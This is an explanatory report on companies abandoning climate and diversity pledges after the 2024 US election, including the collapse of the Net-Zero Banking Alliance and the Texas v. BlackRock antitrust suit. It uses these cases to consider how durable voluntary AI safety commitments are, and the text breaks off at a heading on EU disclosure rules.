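# Corporate retreat from climate and diversity pledges after the 2024 US election, and what it suggests about AI safety pledges

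## What the companies promised and what counts as a retreat

After the US presidential election of November 2024, many large companies gave up promises about climate change and diversity at work. Banks left a climate alliance convened by the United Nations, some companies lowered or dropped their targets for cutting emissions, and others renamed or ended programs for hiring and promoting women and minorities. Since 2023, AI developers have made their own promises about testing their models for dangerous capabilities and keeping them secure. All of these are voluntary pledges, meaning public promises that no law required the companies to make.

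### Net-zero pledges

A net-zero pledge is a promise to cut greenhouse gas emissions until removals balance whatever remains, usually by 2050. A bank burns little fuel itself, so most of its effect on the climate comes from its financed emissions, which are the emissions of the companies it lends to or invests in. A bank's net-zero pledge therefore concerns its clients' emissions as much as its own.

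Client demand started the wave of pledges in finance. According to The Business Times' *How Wall Street turned its back on climate change* (2026), large Japanese and European funds began asking BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, for more environmental products in 2019, and offered it more money to manage in return. In January 2020 its chief executive, Larry Fink, called on every company to confront climate change. ESG investing, which judges companies by environmental, social and governance criteria as well as financial ones, became a selling point across Wall Street, and BlackRock's ESG funds took in nearly $25 billion in 2021. Banks followed, and on 8 March 2021 Wells Fargo became the last of the six largest US banks to make a climate pledge of this kind, as Barrett (2021) reported in Fortune. The organisers of that year's UN climate summit in Glasgow also wanted commitments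 from private finance that they could present as results.

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance (NZBA), the main joint body for banks, ran from April 2021 to October 2025. It started with 43 banks from 23 countries, with assets of $28.5 trillion, according to UNFCCC's *New Financial Alliance for Net Zero Emissions Launches* (2021). Banks joined by signing the *NZBA Commitment Statement* (2021) from the UN Environment Programme's finance initiative (UNEP FI). They promised to align the emissions from their lending and investment with net zero by 2050, set targets for 2030 or sooner in their most polluting sectors, and publish their progress every year. The first targets were due within 18 months of joining and a wider set of sector targets within 36 months, according to UNEP FI's *43 banks launch net zero banking alliance*.

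The text also had gaps. It did not yet cover bond and share issues that a bank arranges for clients without lending its own money. The rules for setting targets were "comply-or-explain", so a bank could depart from them if it gave its reasons. The banks also signed "with the expectation" that governments would keep their own climate promises.

The text that banks signed set deadlines and required yearly reports, so the Business Times understated the commitment when it described membership as requiring little more than good intentions. At the launch, BankTrack, a campaign group that follows bank lending, made the narrower criticism that no bank had to start cutting its fossil fuel finance immediately. The pledge was fairly strict about setting targets but put few limits on lending in the meantime.

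### Diversity programs

Diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs concern who a company hires, promotes and supports at work. Google set its first diversity goals in 2009, according to ESG Today's *Google Eliminates DEI Goals*, but a wave of corporate DEI programs followed the murder of George Floyd, a Black man, by a Minneapolis police officer in May 2020. Public companies then widely adopted DEI as a core part of managing their workforce, at least partly under pressure from investors, consumers and employees, according to *The Miscalculation of Corporate DEI Risk* (Fairfax and Root Martinez, 2026).

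Totals for the money companies promised depend on which companies are counted. Inside Philanthropy's *All Talk?* cites a Washington Post total of $49.5 billion for the 50 largest US companies and their foundations, but calls that figure somewhat deceptive. McKinsey's *Corporate commitments to racial justice* covers the Fortune 1000 and gives totals of more than $66 billion by the end of 2020 and about $200 billion by May 2021. These sums were commitments to fight racial injustice in general and do not measure what companies did about their own hiring.

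In *Our commitments to racial equity*, published in June 2020, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, set a goal of improving the representation of underrepresented groups in leadership by 30 percent by 2025. He also said the company would advertise senior posts externally, recruit more in cities such as Atlanta and Chicago, include DEI in mandatory training for managers, and spend more than $175 million on Black-owned businesses, founders and job seekers. An outsider could check the 30 percent goal against Google's yearly diversity figures, but the other commitments were harder to verify.

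### AI safety pledges

The wave of AI pledges began on 21 July 2023, when the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, the companies agreed to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangers before others did (red-teaming), with cyberattacks and biological weapons as priorities. They also agreed to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They would share safety findings with one another, publish more about what their models can and cannot do, and develop ways to mark audio and images as AI-generated, though apparently not text.

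Ee and O'Brien also noted that the companies did not say how they would decide whether to let the public download a model's weights, or how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. A company could therefore run every test it had promised, find something alarming, and release the model anyway without breaking its pledge.

Later pledges partly filled this gap. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, a larger group of developers promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, documents in which each developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Some frameworks have contained a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if safeguards are not ready.

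Client demand drove the climate pledges, and a public outcry backed by staff and investors drove the diversity pledges. The AI commitments of 2023 came out of talks with the US government, when officials were warning of AI-assisted cyberattacks and stolen models and two senators had proposed legislation on AI and biological weapons. Ee and O'Brien were unsure whether the commitments would help or hinder regulation, and doubted that they would have much force without new law. The administration that obtained the commitments left office in January 2025.

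### Four layers of a pledge

A bank said to have "abandoned its climate pledge" may have resigned from an alliance and changed nothing else, or it may have doubled its lending to coal mines. Dividing a pledge into four layers helps distinguish such cases. A company retreats when it gives up or weakens any one of them.

| Layer | Meaning | Net-zero pledge | Diversity program | AI safety pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
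| Membership | Belonging to a joint body | The NZBA | None in Google's 2020 pledge | The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in July 2023 |
| Wording | What the company says in public | A chief executive's letter on the "climate crisis" | Passages on diversity in an annual report | Public statements that safety comes first |
| Target | The measurable goal it sets itself | Emission cuts by 2030, sector by sector | 30 percent better representation in leadership by 2025 | Nearest equivalent: a capability level that triggers stronger safeguards |
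| Practice | What it does | Which companies it lends to | Recruiting, training, staff groups | Testing models, guarding weights |

Citigroup (Citi), the third-largest US bank, dropped one layer of its climate pledge, its membership of the NZBA, and kept the rest on paper. It had belonged to the alliance from the start, according to American Banker's *JPMorgan joins Net-Zero Banking Alliance with emissions pledge*, and left on 31 December 2024. In Citi's *Statement regarding the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero and Net Zero* (2024), the bank said it was leaving because it had made progress towards its own goals and wanted to concentrate on the alliance's parent body, which was turning to finance for emerging markets. It added that it remained committed to reaching net zero.

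The wording changed as well. Jane Fraser announced Citi's pledge on her first day as chief executive (Citi, 2021). She opened her post with "The climate crisis is among the top critical challenges" and wrote of an urgent need for collective action. Her letter in Citi's *2025 Sustainability Report* (2026) opens by discussing a new world order and geopolitical shocks, and its theme is resilience. The word "climate" appears in the letter only once, in the description of a Japanese bond.

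In the same report, from July 2026, Citi keeps its goal of net zero in its financing by 2050 and in its own operations by 2030, and it still has 2030 targets for ten sectors. However, a company can weaken a target without changing its figure. Citi also has a goal of $1 trillion in "sustainable finance" by 2030, and Trellis' *Citi refines $1 trillion ‘sustainable finance’ pledge* (2026) reports that the bank now also counts nuclear energy, nature-based solutions and the work of a new team that finances energy-efficient data centers. This makes the goal easier to reach, though it is arguable whether it is a retreat, since nuclear power emits little carbon.

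Practice is the hardest layer to judge. Several environmental groups cited by Trellis estimate that Citi put $45.3 billion into fossil fuels in 2025, and the bank's own disclosure shows more than twice as much finance going to fossil fuels as to low-carbon energy. Neither figure proves a retreat, because that would require showing that Citi's earlier practice was better, and the NZBA had never asked for an immediate cut. The evidence on reporting is clearer. The alliance's members had promised to publish their progress every year, but Citi's 2026 report has no new figures on its ten sector targets. The latest figures, in its 2024 climate report, show mixed progress.

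Other companies gave up different parts of their pledges. In January 2025, after all six of the largest US banks had left the NZBA, Sierra Club's *Regardless of Net-Zero Alliance Membership, Major US Banks Must Uphold Their Climate Action Commitments* (2025) noted that the exits had not changed the banks' own net-zero commitments. In February, according to ESG Dive, Wells Fargo dropped its target for financed emissions, the large part of a bank's pledge, along with its 2030 sector targets, but kept its goal of net zero in its own operations.

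On 5 February 2025, Google told staff that it would no longer have "aspirational goals" for diversity, as The Star's *Google unwinds employee diversity goals, citing Trump’s DEI orders* (2025) reported. It had already announced in its 2023 diversity report that it had met the 30 percent goal, so it gave up the prospect of another one. It also changed the wording of its annual report. TechRepublic's *Google Halts Its Diversity and Inclusion Hiring Goals* adds that the company still planned to keep its groups for underrepresented employees and continue expanding its offices in diverse cities.

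### Who can make a company keep its word

No regulator enforces a voluntary pledge. If anything outside the company holds it to the pledge, it is usually a constituency, meaning a group that wants the pledge kept and can penalize the company for dropping it. People whose homes will flood in a warmer climate have good reason to want a bank's net-zero pledge kept, but they are not a constituency unless they own its shares, hold accounts there or can sue, because otherwise the bank loses nothing by dropping the pledge.

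Citi made its 2021 pledge under pressure from shareholders, at least on the campaigners' account. The shareholder group As You Sow and several other investors, including religious orders, had filed a shareholder resolution asking the bank to disclose whether and how it would cut the emissions from its financing. They withdrew it when Citi announced its goal, according to As You Sow's *Under New Leadership, Citi Joins Other Leading U.S. Banks in Setting Net-Zero* (2021). In the same release, the group complained that Wells Fargo was trying to keep a similar proposal off its ballot. Wells Fargo made its own pledge a week later. The other five large banks had all made pledges by then, so their example may have influenced Wells Fargo as much as the shareholders did.

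People who want a pledge dropped can use the same means. During the 2021 Glasgow summit, Republican state treasurers began planning to oppose climate finance, and within months they had withdrawn more than $1 billion of their states' money from BlackRock.

### The political dates

Four dates recur in accounts of the retreats.

- **29 June 2023:** the Supreme Court rules that Harvard and the University of North Carolina may not take race into account in admissions. The ruling concerns colleges, but it makes employers' programs look more open to challenge.
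- **5 November 2024:** Donald Trump wins the presidential election.
- **20 January 2025:** on his first day in office Trump orders the United States out of the Paris climate agreement and an end to DEI programs in federal agencies.
- **21 January 2025:** he signs Executive Order 14173, which extends the pressure to companies with federal contracts by requiring them to certify that they run no unlawful DEI programs.

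The Nightly's *Google dumps diversity goals as US President Donald Trump shakes up DEI* reports that Google's head of personnel cited two of these causes together, recent court decisions and Trump's orders, in her email to staff.

Many retreats came soon after the election. All six large US banks left the NZBA within about five weeks in December and early January. But some retreats began before the election. The NZBA's parent body cut its ties with a UN-backed campaign in late 2022, after new language against coal finance had led conservative activists to discuss antitrust suits. The Wealth Advisor's *JPMorgan Completes Wall Street's Retreat From Key Cimate Alliance* reports that Morgan Stanley weakened its emission targets in October 2024, a month before the vote. Google said in February 2025 that it had been reviewing its diversity programs for a year, so the review would have begun well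 before Trump's victory.

The date of a retreat therefore does not establish its cause. A company that dropped a pledge in early 2025 may have feared a lawsuit or the loss of a federal contract, found the target too expensive, or followed competitors that had dropped theirs. It may also have noticed that the shareholders, customers and employees who once wanted the pledge had stopped pressing for it. Which of these causes also affect AI developers?

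## How the net-zero finance alliances came apart

Leaving an alliance was the most visible climate retreat. In October 2024, a month before the election, the Net-Zero Banking Alliance (NZBA) had 144 member banks in 44 countries. They held $74 trillion, or 41 percent of the world's banking assets, according to Iyer and Tan's *Quitting climate alliances risks trust and transparency for banks* (2025). A year later the alliance had closed. Insurers and asset managers had similar alliances, and all three belonged to the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero (GFANZ). The insurers' alliance failed before the banks' did, and the asset managers' alliance survived with a much weaker pledge.

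### The insurers

By mid-2023, more than a year before the election, many of the largest insurers had left the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance, citing antitrust concerns, according to *Dropouts* (Samriddhi, 2025). Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict trade, and a joint promise about which industries to insure might look like such an agreement. In 2024 the insurance alliance made much the same move as the NZBA would a year later, according to *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (Jessop, 2025).

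The insurers left while Joe Biden was president, under pressure from Republican officials in the states and in Congress. That pressure was enough to empty their alliance without any hostility from the White House.

### The banks

Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance on 6 December 2024. Wells Fargo followed two weeks later, Citi and Bank of America on 31 December, and Morgan Stanley on 2 January, according to Samriddhi. JPMorgan Chase, the last of the six, left a few days after that.

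Canada's six largest banks had left the alliance by the end of January, according to ESG Dive (2025). By early April, the Australian bank Macquarie and five of the six Japanese members had left too. In *What does the NZBA exodus tell us about banks’ climate ambitions?*, the Dutch bank ABN AMRO put the loss from the December and January exits at 22 percent of the alliance's assets. Iyer and Tan put the share held by all the banks that had left by April at almost 39 percent.

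The remaining members then loosened the rules. They had promised to align their lending with the Paris Agreement's more ambitious warming limit of 1.5°C. In mid-April they voted overwhelmingly to accept the agreement's weaker limit, "well below 2°C", according to the campaign group Market Forces' *NZBA waters down ambition amid worsening outlook* (2025). Market Forces complained that the vote also relaxed the requirements for setting targets and reporting on them.

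The vote to ease the alliance's terms did not stop members from leaving. Triodos, a Dutch bank that markets itself on ethical lending, left because it considered the new rules too weak. HSBC, Barclays and UBS also left over the summer, for their part despite the easier terms. On 27 August 2025 the steering group paused the alliance's activities and asked members to vote on replacing it with published guidance, as UNEP FI (2025) announced. On 3 October the NZBA reported that members had agreed, and it ceased operations immediately.

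The guidance on how banks should set climate targets is still online. Its latest version no longer mentions the alliance or its signatories and refers to banks in general, according to ESG Dive. Any bank can use it without having to report to anyone on whether it does. Sustainability Online's *Banks scaling back net-zero and climate commitments* (2026) reports that leading banks have been scaling back their own commitments.

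Some observers think cost mattered more than politics. Currency's *Banks retreat from climate change commitments* (2025) argues that the banks "didn't need much of a push", because fossil fuels were still profitable and deep cuts in emissions were expensive. It finds the alliances' earlier success more puzzling than the banks' retreat. In Mongabay's *Banking alliance aimed at limiting fossil fuel investments collapses* (2025), Allison Fajans-Turner of the campaign group Rainforest Action Network says that banks everywhere were "getting cold feet" as the time came to write detailed transition plans. Samriddhi suggests that the decisive change may have been the alliance's extension of its rules to capital markets, the bond and share issues that the original text had left out.

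The order of events only partly supports this explanation. If banks had been leaving mainly because the rules were too demanding, the April vote should have slowed the exits, but three of Europe's largest banks left within about four months of it. The vote still left banks with the work of planning, though, and those three may already have decided to leave.

### The asset managers

The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative (NZAM) was the equivalent body for companies that invest other people's money. Thirty managers founded it in December 2020, according to Valori's *Per l’Alleanza degli asset manager per il clima un nuovo inizio* (2026). By the start of 2025 it had roughly 330 members with more than $50 trillion under management.

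BlackRock left the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative (NZAM) in January 2025. NZAM then suspended its activities and removed its commitment text and list of signatories from its website. In October 2025 it announced that it would no longer ask members to align their portfolios with net zero by 2050, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025). It relaunched on 25 February 2026. A signatory now promises to support investments in line with the global goal of net zero, without a date, and decides for itself how and when to do so.

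*NZAM Revived* (Grogan-Fenn, 2026) reports that about 80 managers left between the suspension and the relaunch. More than 250 signed the new text, but none of the world's nine largest managers did. State Street's British and other European subsidiaries are among the signatories, while its US business is not, which suggests that a manager's willingness to sign depends partly on where it could be sued.

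NZAM attributed the change to "jurisdictional realities", since some governments have set net-zero dates later than 2050. The new text probably also carries less legal risk, because the signatories no longer promise to reach the same result by the same date.

Membership has barely moved since. The new statement had 254 signatories in autumn 2026 (Marchal, 2026, *Ofi Invest AM rejoint la Net Zero Asset Managers*). Ofi Invest, a French manager with nearly €200 billion, joined on 29 September. Its chief executive said the decision publicly formalized practices the company had followed for years. A pledge on these terms attracts companies that already comply with it, so the number of signatories is a poor way to tell whether it changes anyone's behavior.

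One related alliance, made up of export credit agencies, has reported growth. These agencies are mostly government-backed, and they lend to exporters and their customers or insure them against losses. The alliance announced that its members' committed portfolios had risen by 58 percent to $376 billion, according to Sustainability Online's *Net-zero committed portfolios up by 58%, NZECA report finds* (2026). Public agencies do not compete for business as banks do, and they have less to fear from Texas's Republican attorney general.

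### Why a joint pledge invites an antitrust claim

US antitrust law generally lets companies choose their own customers, including when a bank denies a coal company a loan because of the bank's climate target. The coal company can then go to another bank. But if all the large banks have promised one another to refuse, it may find no lender at all. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, even if the companies involved have good intentions.

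No bank made a promise like that under the NZBA's comply-or-explain rules. But plaintiffs seldom have a signed agreement to restrain trade, and courts let them prove one with circumstantial evidence. They first have to show parallel conduct, meaning that competitors did similar things at about the same time. They also need "plus factors", additional facts that make an agreement more likely than coincidence.

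An alliance produces both kinds of evidence, because it has a common text and a public list of members with the date each one signed. Plaintiffs have a much weaker case against a bank that sets the same target without consulting its competitors, because Section 1 does not apply to decisions a company makes alone. A bank could therefore reduce its legal risk by leaving the NZBA and keeping its target, as Citi and several others said they were doing. The same distinction could matter to AI developers that agree with each other to hold back a model.

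Republican officials used this argument long before a court had considered it. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents, and a number of them opened investigations into financial companies' joint climate commitments. The law firm Kelley Drye writes in *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit* (2026) that they also relied on consumer protection law and on the duty to manage clients' money in the clients' interest. Some states passed laws that restrict or penalize contracts with companies deemed to discriminate against particular industries, so a bank could lose state business without a court ruling against it.

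The Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee ran its own inquiry into whether climate alliances amounted to collusion. Jessop reports that the NZBA lost many of its members amid allegations from US lawmakers that membership broke antitrust rules. A congressional committee can demand internal documents, which may be useful to anyone who wants to sue, but it cannot fine a bank.

### Texas v. BlackRock

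The most important test of the argument began on 27 November 2024, nine days before Goldman Sachs left the NZBA, when Texas and ten other states, later joined by two more, sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, three of the world's largest asset managers. In the complaint, which the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance published as *Texas et al. v. BlackRock, Inc. et al* (2024), the states alleged that coal producers had spent four years obeying "the commands of Larry Fink" and his fellow asset managers instead of responding to the market. They also alleged that the managers had used their shares to hold down coal output, raising both electricity bills and the value of their own investments.

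The states made two federal antitrust claims. They alleged that the three managers had violated the Sherman Act by agreeing to act together. They also alleged that the managers' shareholdings, and how the managers voted those shares, violated Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which prohibits buying or using shares in a way that may substantially lessen competition.

On 1 August 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas allowed most of the case to proceed. BlackRock and Vanguard had allegedly joined one climate initiative on the same day, and State Street a few weeks later. In assessing the Sherman Act claim in the *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025), the judge treated this as parallel conduct and counted the managers' "shared moral imperative to combat climate change" among the plus factors. This reasoning is a problem for any climate alliance, because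 members ordinarily sign the same text for the same stated reason, and that could help to show a conspiracy.

On the Clayton Act claim, the judge considered how much influence the managers had. Together they owned about 25 to 34 percent of seven of the nine coal companies in the case, and he cited a Supreme Court decision in which a 23 percent holding had been enough. However, a single shareholder owned that 23 percent, while the managers' figure combines their separate holdings. The Clayton Act exempts investors who buy shares purely as an investment, but the judge held that they lose this exemption if they use their votes to reduce competition.

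This second claim does not require an agreement, so acting alone protects an asset manager less fully than it protects a bank. A manager with a large enough holding could face the claim over its own votes, while a bank that only lends to coal companies has no shares to vote.

At that stage the judge had to assume that the states' allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish that any of this happened. The states pointed out that the nine companies' output had fallen by 18 to 19 percent between 2019 and 2022 while prices rose by 21 to 25 percent, and that privately owned coal companies in one of the markets had increased production. But those years included a pandemic and an energy crisis, and the states would still have to prove that the shareholders caused the decline.

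By then, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce federal antitrust law, had sided with the states. They filed a joint statement supporting the states in May 2025, according to the Climate Litigation Database's page on *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*.

Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million, a small sum for a company of its size. In the *Settlement Agreement* (2026), published by the Missouri Attorney General, Vanguard promises not to press any company to take a particular course to reduce its emissions. It must leave the Principles for Responsible Investment, a UN-backed network of investors, and stay out of any organization that advocates specific emissions targets or requires members to make climate commitments. The agreement names NZAM as an example. These restrictions last for five years and do not cover Vanguard's funds outside the United States.

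Vanguard denied any wrongdoing and said it settled only to avoid the burden and expense of litigation. The legal threat therefore kept a large company out of climate alliances without a trial. The practical effect may have been limited, however. Timothy Smith of the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a group of religious investors, told Grogan-Fenn that Vanguard had already adopted most of these positions. State Street called the suit "baseless and without merit" and continued to fight it alongside BlackRock, according to Insurance Journal's *Vanguard Settles Collusion Suit for $29.5 Million* (2026).

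The two remaining defendants then challenged the part of the case about electricity customers. They argued that the path from their investments to a household's bill "stretches through multiple intervening markets and countless nonparties", as Perera (2026) reported in *BlackRock, State Street Push To Trim Red State AGs' Suit*. Their argument draws on a 1977 Supreme Court rule that generally prevents people who bought a product indirectly from claiming damages under federal antitrust law.

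In early November 2026, Jarvis (2026), in *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed*, reported that the judge had narrowed the coal suit against the asset managers but let Iowa and Nebraska continue with claims on behalf of their electricity consumers. Two years after the states filed their complaint, the court has still not decided whether joining a climate initiative helped the managers break the law.

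The 1977 rule has also hurt plaintiffs on the other side of the climate dispute. Michigan accused four oil companies and their trade association of conspiring since 1979 to suppress renewable energy. A federal court dismissed the suit in September 2026, largely because the state could not show that the alleged conspiracy had directly raised energy prices. Mondaq's *Michigan's Novel Antitrust Climate Suit Against Energy Companies Dismissed* (2026) adds that the Justice Department supported the oil companies on this point. A company assessing its legal risk could reasonably conclude that federal officials were more worried about climate alliances than about the oil industry.

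Texas's Republican leaders once blacklisted BlackRock for its climate policies, and the state is still suing the company. But BlackRock has since won those leaders back while investing in data centers and the gas plants that power them, according to Bernd (2026) in *How BlackRock Became Texas’ Comeback Kid*.

### How one exit can cause the next

Most Canadian and Japanese banks left within months of the US banks, even though Texas did not sue the banks and they had less to fear from its attorney general than the US banks did. One possible reason is that each exit made it harder for the others to stay. Critics could concentrate on fewer targets, and an alliance without the largest US banks had less prestige to offer. Leaving also became easier, since later exits attract less attention than the first.

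The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this kind of process in 1978 with what he called threshold models. In this hypothetical example, six banks belong to an alliance. Each has a threshold, the number of other banks that must leave before it does.

| Bank | Threshold, case 1 | Result | Threshold, case 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Leaves | 0 | Leaves |
| B | 1 | Leaves | 2 | Stays |
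| C | 2 | Leaves | 2 | Stays |
| D | 3 | Leaves | 3 | Stays |
| E | 4 | Leaves | 4 | Stays |
| F | 5 | Leaves | 5 | Stays |

In the first case, bank A leaves without waiting for anyone. That one exit is enough for B to leave, two exits are enough for C, and so on until the alliance is empty. In the second case, B waits for two exits instead of one. Bank A still leaves, but no other bank is willing to leave after only one exit, so the remaining five stay.

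The banks' attitudes are almost the same in both cases, with an average threshold of 2.5 in the first and about 2.7 in the second. Yet all six banks leave the first alliance, and only one leaves the second. An observer who saw all six leave might conclude that they all wanted to, although five of them would have stayed if A had stayed.

In the model, an outside event can also start a collapse. Suppose that in the second case an election or a lawsuit makes every bank a little more willing to leave, so that each positive threshold falls by one. B and C now need only one exit, so both follow A, and the other three then leave too. Political pressure and imitation can therefore both explain a collapse, because pressure too weak to drive out every bank directly can still set off a chain of exits that does.

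Real exits are harder to interpret, because six banks might have left on the same dates if each had responded to the election result and ignored the others. Citi and Bank of America left on the same day, which fits both imitation and independent decisions. The spread of exits to Canada, Japan and Europe fits imitation somewhat better, although many of the banks there also do business in the United States and had their own reasons to avoid a quarrel with its government.

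After other banks left, the alliance weakened its rules, and Triodos then left because of the weaker rules. Concessions that make a reluctant member more likely to stay can drive away a committed one, a complication the model leaves out.

### What share prices say about the exits

If membership was costly, a bank's shares should have fallen when it joined and risen when it left. Economists can check this with an event study. They predict a share's return around an announcement from how it normally moves with the market, then subtract that prediction from the actual return to get the abnormal return. If a share that normally moves in line with the market falls by 1 percent on a day when the market rises by 1 percent, its abnormal return is about minus 2 percent.

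Yildirim and Vanwalleghem (2026), in *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance*, applied this method to both joining and leaving, using signing dates from the alliance. Founding members' shares fell by an average of 2 percent when they joined. Neither later signings nor exits had a significant effect. The economists conclude that investors at first considered the commitments credible but costly, and that the alliance then lost credibility as it weakened its governance and members left.

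The founders joined together when the alliance launched in April 2021, so the estimate of a 2 percent fall depends on how their shares moved around one date. Other news that affected large banks in those days, but not the market as a whole, could account for some of the fall.

Hartanto and colleagues looked only at the exits, using a sample of 102 listed banks from December 2024 to August 2025. On average, the banks that left had no statistically or economically significant abnormal returns. Investors tended to react more favorably to exits by US banks than to exits by others. On several exit dates, banks that were still members had negative abnormal returns. The researchers infer that investors came to see continued membership as harmful to a bank's value once the alliance had begun to lose credibility.

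The share-price losses among remaining members are the best evidence that exits prompted further exits, because the threshold model assumes that staying becomes more costly as others leave. But the losses did not follow every exit, and they cannot show whether investors feared a lawsuit against the remaining members or simply thought the alliance had become a waste of effort.

The lack of a gain for the banks that left is even harder to interpret. It could mean that membership had not hurt them financially, that investors expected the loss of climate-minded clients to offset a lower risk of lawsuits, or that investors had already guessed the banks would leave. Citi's exit probably surprised few people after Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo had left, and an event study measures only the reaction to unexpected news. The better reaction to US exits fits the view that legal and political pressure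 contributed to the exits, because that pressure was strongest in the United States. But a share price reflects what investors think of a decision, and the executives who made it may have had other reasons.

Research on lending makes the cost explanation less convincing. "Business as usual", a study by economists including professors from Columbia and MIT, found that NZBA members were just as likely as other banks to offer favorable loans to companies implicated in climate change, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why a Net-Zero Pledge Nets Zero Progress* (2024). The investors who sold shares in the founding banks in 2021 may have expected restrictions on lending that the banks never imposed. If membership had not changed whom a bank lent to, leaving would not have won back much business. The legal and political risks of membership would then be the more plausible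 reason for leaving, unless the bank expected the next round of rules to be stricter.

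## Why companies cut their own climate targets

The six largest US banks all still had their own climate targets just after they left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. Since then, several US and Canadian banks have dropped targets, and some have loosened their policies on which projects to finance. Most cited feasibility and cost, and hardly mentioned the law.

### Who cut what, and the reasons they gave

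Wells Fargo was the first of the six to go further, dropping its targets for financed emissions in February 2025. It said that many of the conditions its clients needed to cut their emissions had not come about. Brochard, Diaz Puerto and colleagues (2025) report in *State of the Banking Transition 2025*, an annual assessment by the TPI Centre at the London School of Economics (LSE), that the bank cancelled its targets for all five sectors it had covered. It also removed its climate disclosures from public sources, which makes any later change in its lending harder for outsiders to see.

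Two of Canada's largest banks followed in April 2026. In 2022, RBC had set 2030 targets for the emissions it financed in oil and gas, power generation and car manufacturing. It concluded that they were "not reasonably achievable", according to The Canadian Press' *RBC, Scotiabank pull back on climate goals* (2026). It kept its ambition of net zero by 2050 but said that reaching it would take supportive policy and better technology. Scotiabank dropped both its 2030 targets and its 2050 goal. It cited US cuts to the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 law that subsidized clean energy, and Canada's decisions to end its consumer carbon tax and not to cap emissions from oil and gas. It also cited slow progress in carbon capture and AI's rising demand for energy.

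These explanations have some merit. A bank's financed emissions depend on what its clients do, and if electricity demand jumps and utilities build gas plants to meet it, the bank's figures get worse even if it lends to the same companies as before. But the bank could still reach its target by lending less to those utilities. RBC presumably used "not achievable" to mean not achievable without turning away business it wanted to keep. A bank that withdraws a target in 2026 also avoids reporting in 2030 that it missed it.

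JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs both had policies against financing certain coal and Arctic drilling projects. The Rainforest Action Network says both banks now review these projects case by case, according to Common Dreams' *Voluntary Pledges 'Aren’t Working,' Report Shows*. A bank could still refuse every project it reviews, but if it accepts one, outsiders can't point to a broken rule. The group blames political pressure for such changes. It also counts 12 of 15 North American banks as having no meaningful fossil fuel commitments left, though that depends on what it considers meaningful.

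Brochard and colleagues found smaller changes too, such as banks replacing "commitment" and "target" with "ambition" and "aspiration", or adding that they might grant exceptions to a policy without explaining how. The retreat has also reached Europe. Grist lists HSBC, NatWest and Santander among the banks that have weakened or scrapped targets since the Net-Zero Banking Alliance closed.

For an oil company, a climate target can mean selling less of its main product. In 2020 BP promised to cut its oil and gas output by 40 percent by 2030. It lowered the target to 25 percent in February 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices and oil companies' profits. In February 2025 it dropped the target, announced that output would grow, and moved investment from low-carbon energy back to oil and gas. Its chief executive at the time, Murray Auchincloss, said BP had gone too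 far and too fast.

Google and Microsoft, which both signed the AI safety commitments of 2023, had also made climate promises for 2030. Google aims for net zero across its operations and suppliers, and Microsoft aims to be "carbon negative", removing more carbon than it emits. Both companies kept these goals in their 2025 environmental reports. By then Google's emissions were about 50% above their 2019 level and Microsoft's were almost 25% above their 2020 level, in large part because both were building data centers. Neither company has broken its promise yet, because the deadline is 2030, but emissions would have to fall very steeply to meet it.

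### Whether target-setting is shrinking or growing

The TPI Centre's *State of the Banking Transition 2026*, published in October 2026, is the broadest recent assessment of large banks and covers 36 of them. It finds that banks have lowered their climate ambition overall in the past three years. Banks set the most sector targets in 2022 and 2023 and have set far fewer since. None of the banks that the centre followed throughout the three years set a new 2030 target in 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's report on the assessment, net-zero commitments declined more than anything else the centre measures.

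Some of that slowdown would have happened anyway. A bank that has already set 2030 targets for its main sectors has fewer left to set, and a 2030 target set in 2026 leaves only four years to meet it. The cancellations are better evidence of a retreat, and until recently there were few. In the 2025 assessment, Wells Fargo was the only bank to abandon its sector targets. Four others extended theirs to new sectors, and Morgan Stanley, which had by then left the NZBA, set six new ones, including the only targets in the sample for chemicals and diversified mining. Among the banks with targets, those the centre had also assessed the year before covered an average of 6.5 sectors, up from 5.9.

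The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which checks companies' emission targets against climate science, is more optimistic. Its chief executive, Kennedy, argues in *Was 2025 really the year of climate retreat?* that corporate target-setting is "stronger than ever in scale". The SBTi's standing depends on companies wanting its approval, so he has an interest in saying so. But his claim and the TPI Centre's can both be true, because he is talking about companies of all kinds and the centre looks at 36 very large banks.

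Even within finance, the trend depends on whether firms are counted equally or weighted by assets. *2025 could mark a tipping point for the low-carbon energy transition*, by Husing, Moraes and Macfarland, uses S&P Global survey data to show that the share of financial companies with a net-zero target for their portfolios rose from 15 percent in 2023 to 22 percent in 2025. The research group Climate Policy Initiative weights 1,500 institutions by their assets. *As alianças caíram. A evidência fica*, in Dinheiro Vivo, reports that on this measure the share of assets held by institutions making progress on their targets fell from 27 to 26 percent in 2025, and the share held by those making progress on putting targets into effect fell from 43 to 40 percent. A small asset manager's first target counts as much as JPMorgan's in the S&P figures but barely affects the asset-weighted ones. Smaller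 firms are probably still setting targets while some of the largest, which matter more for emissions, pull back.

### What the EU's disclosure rules do

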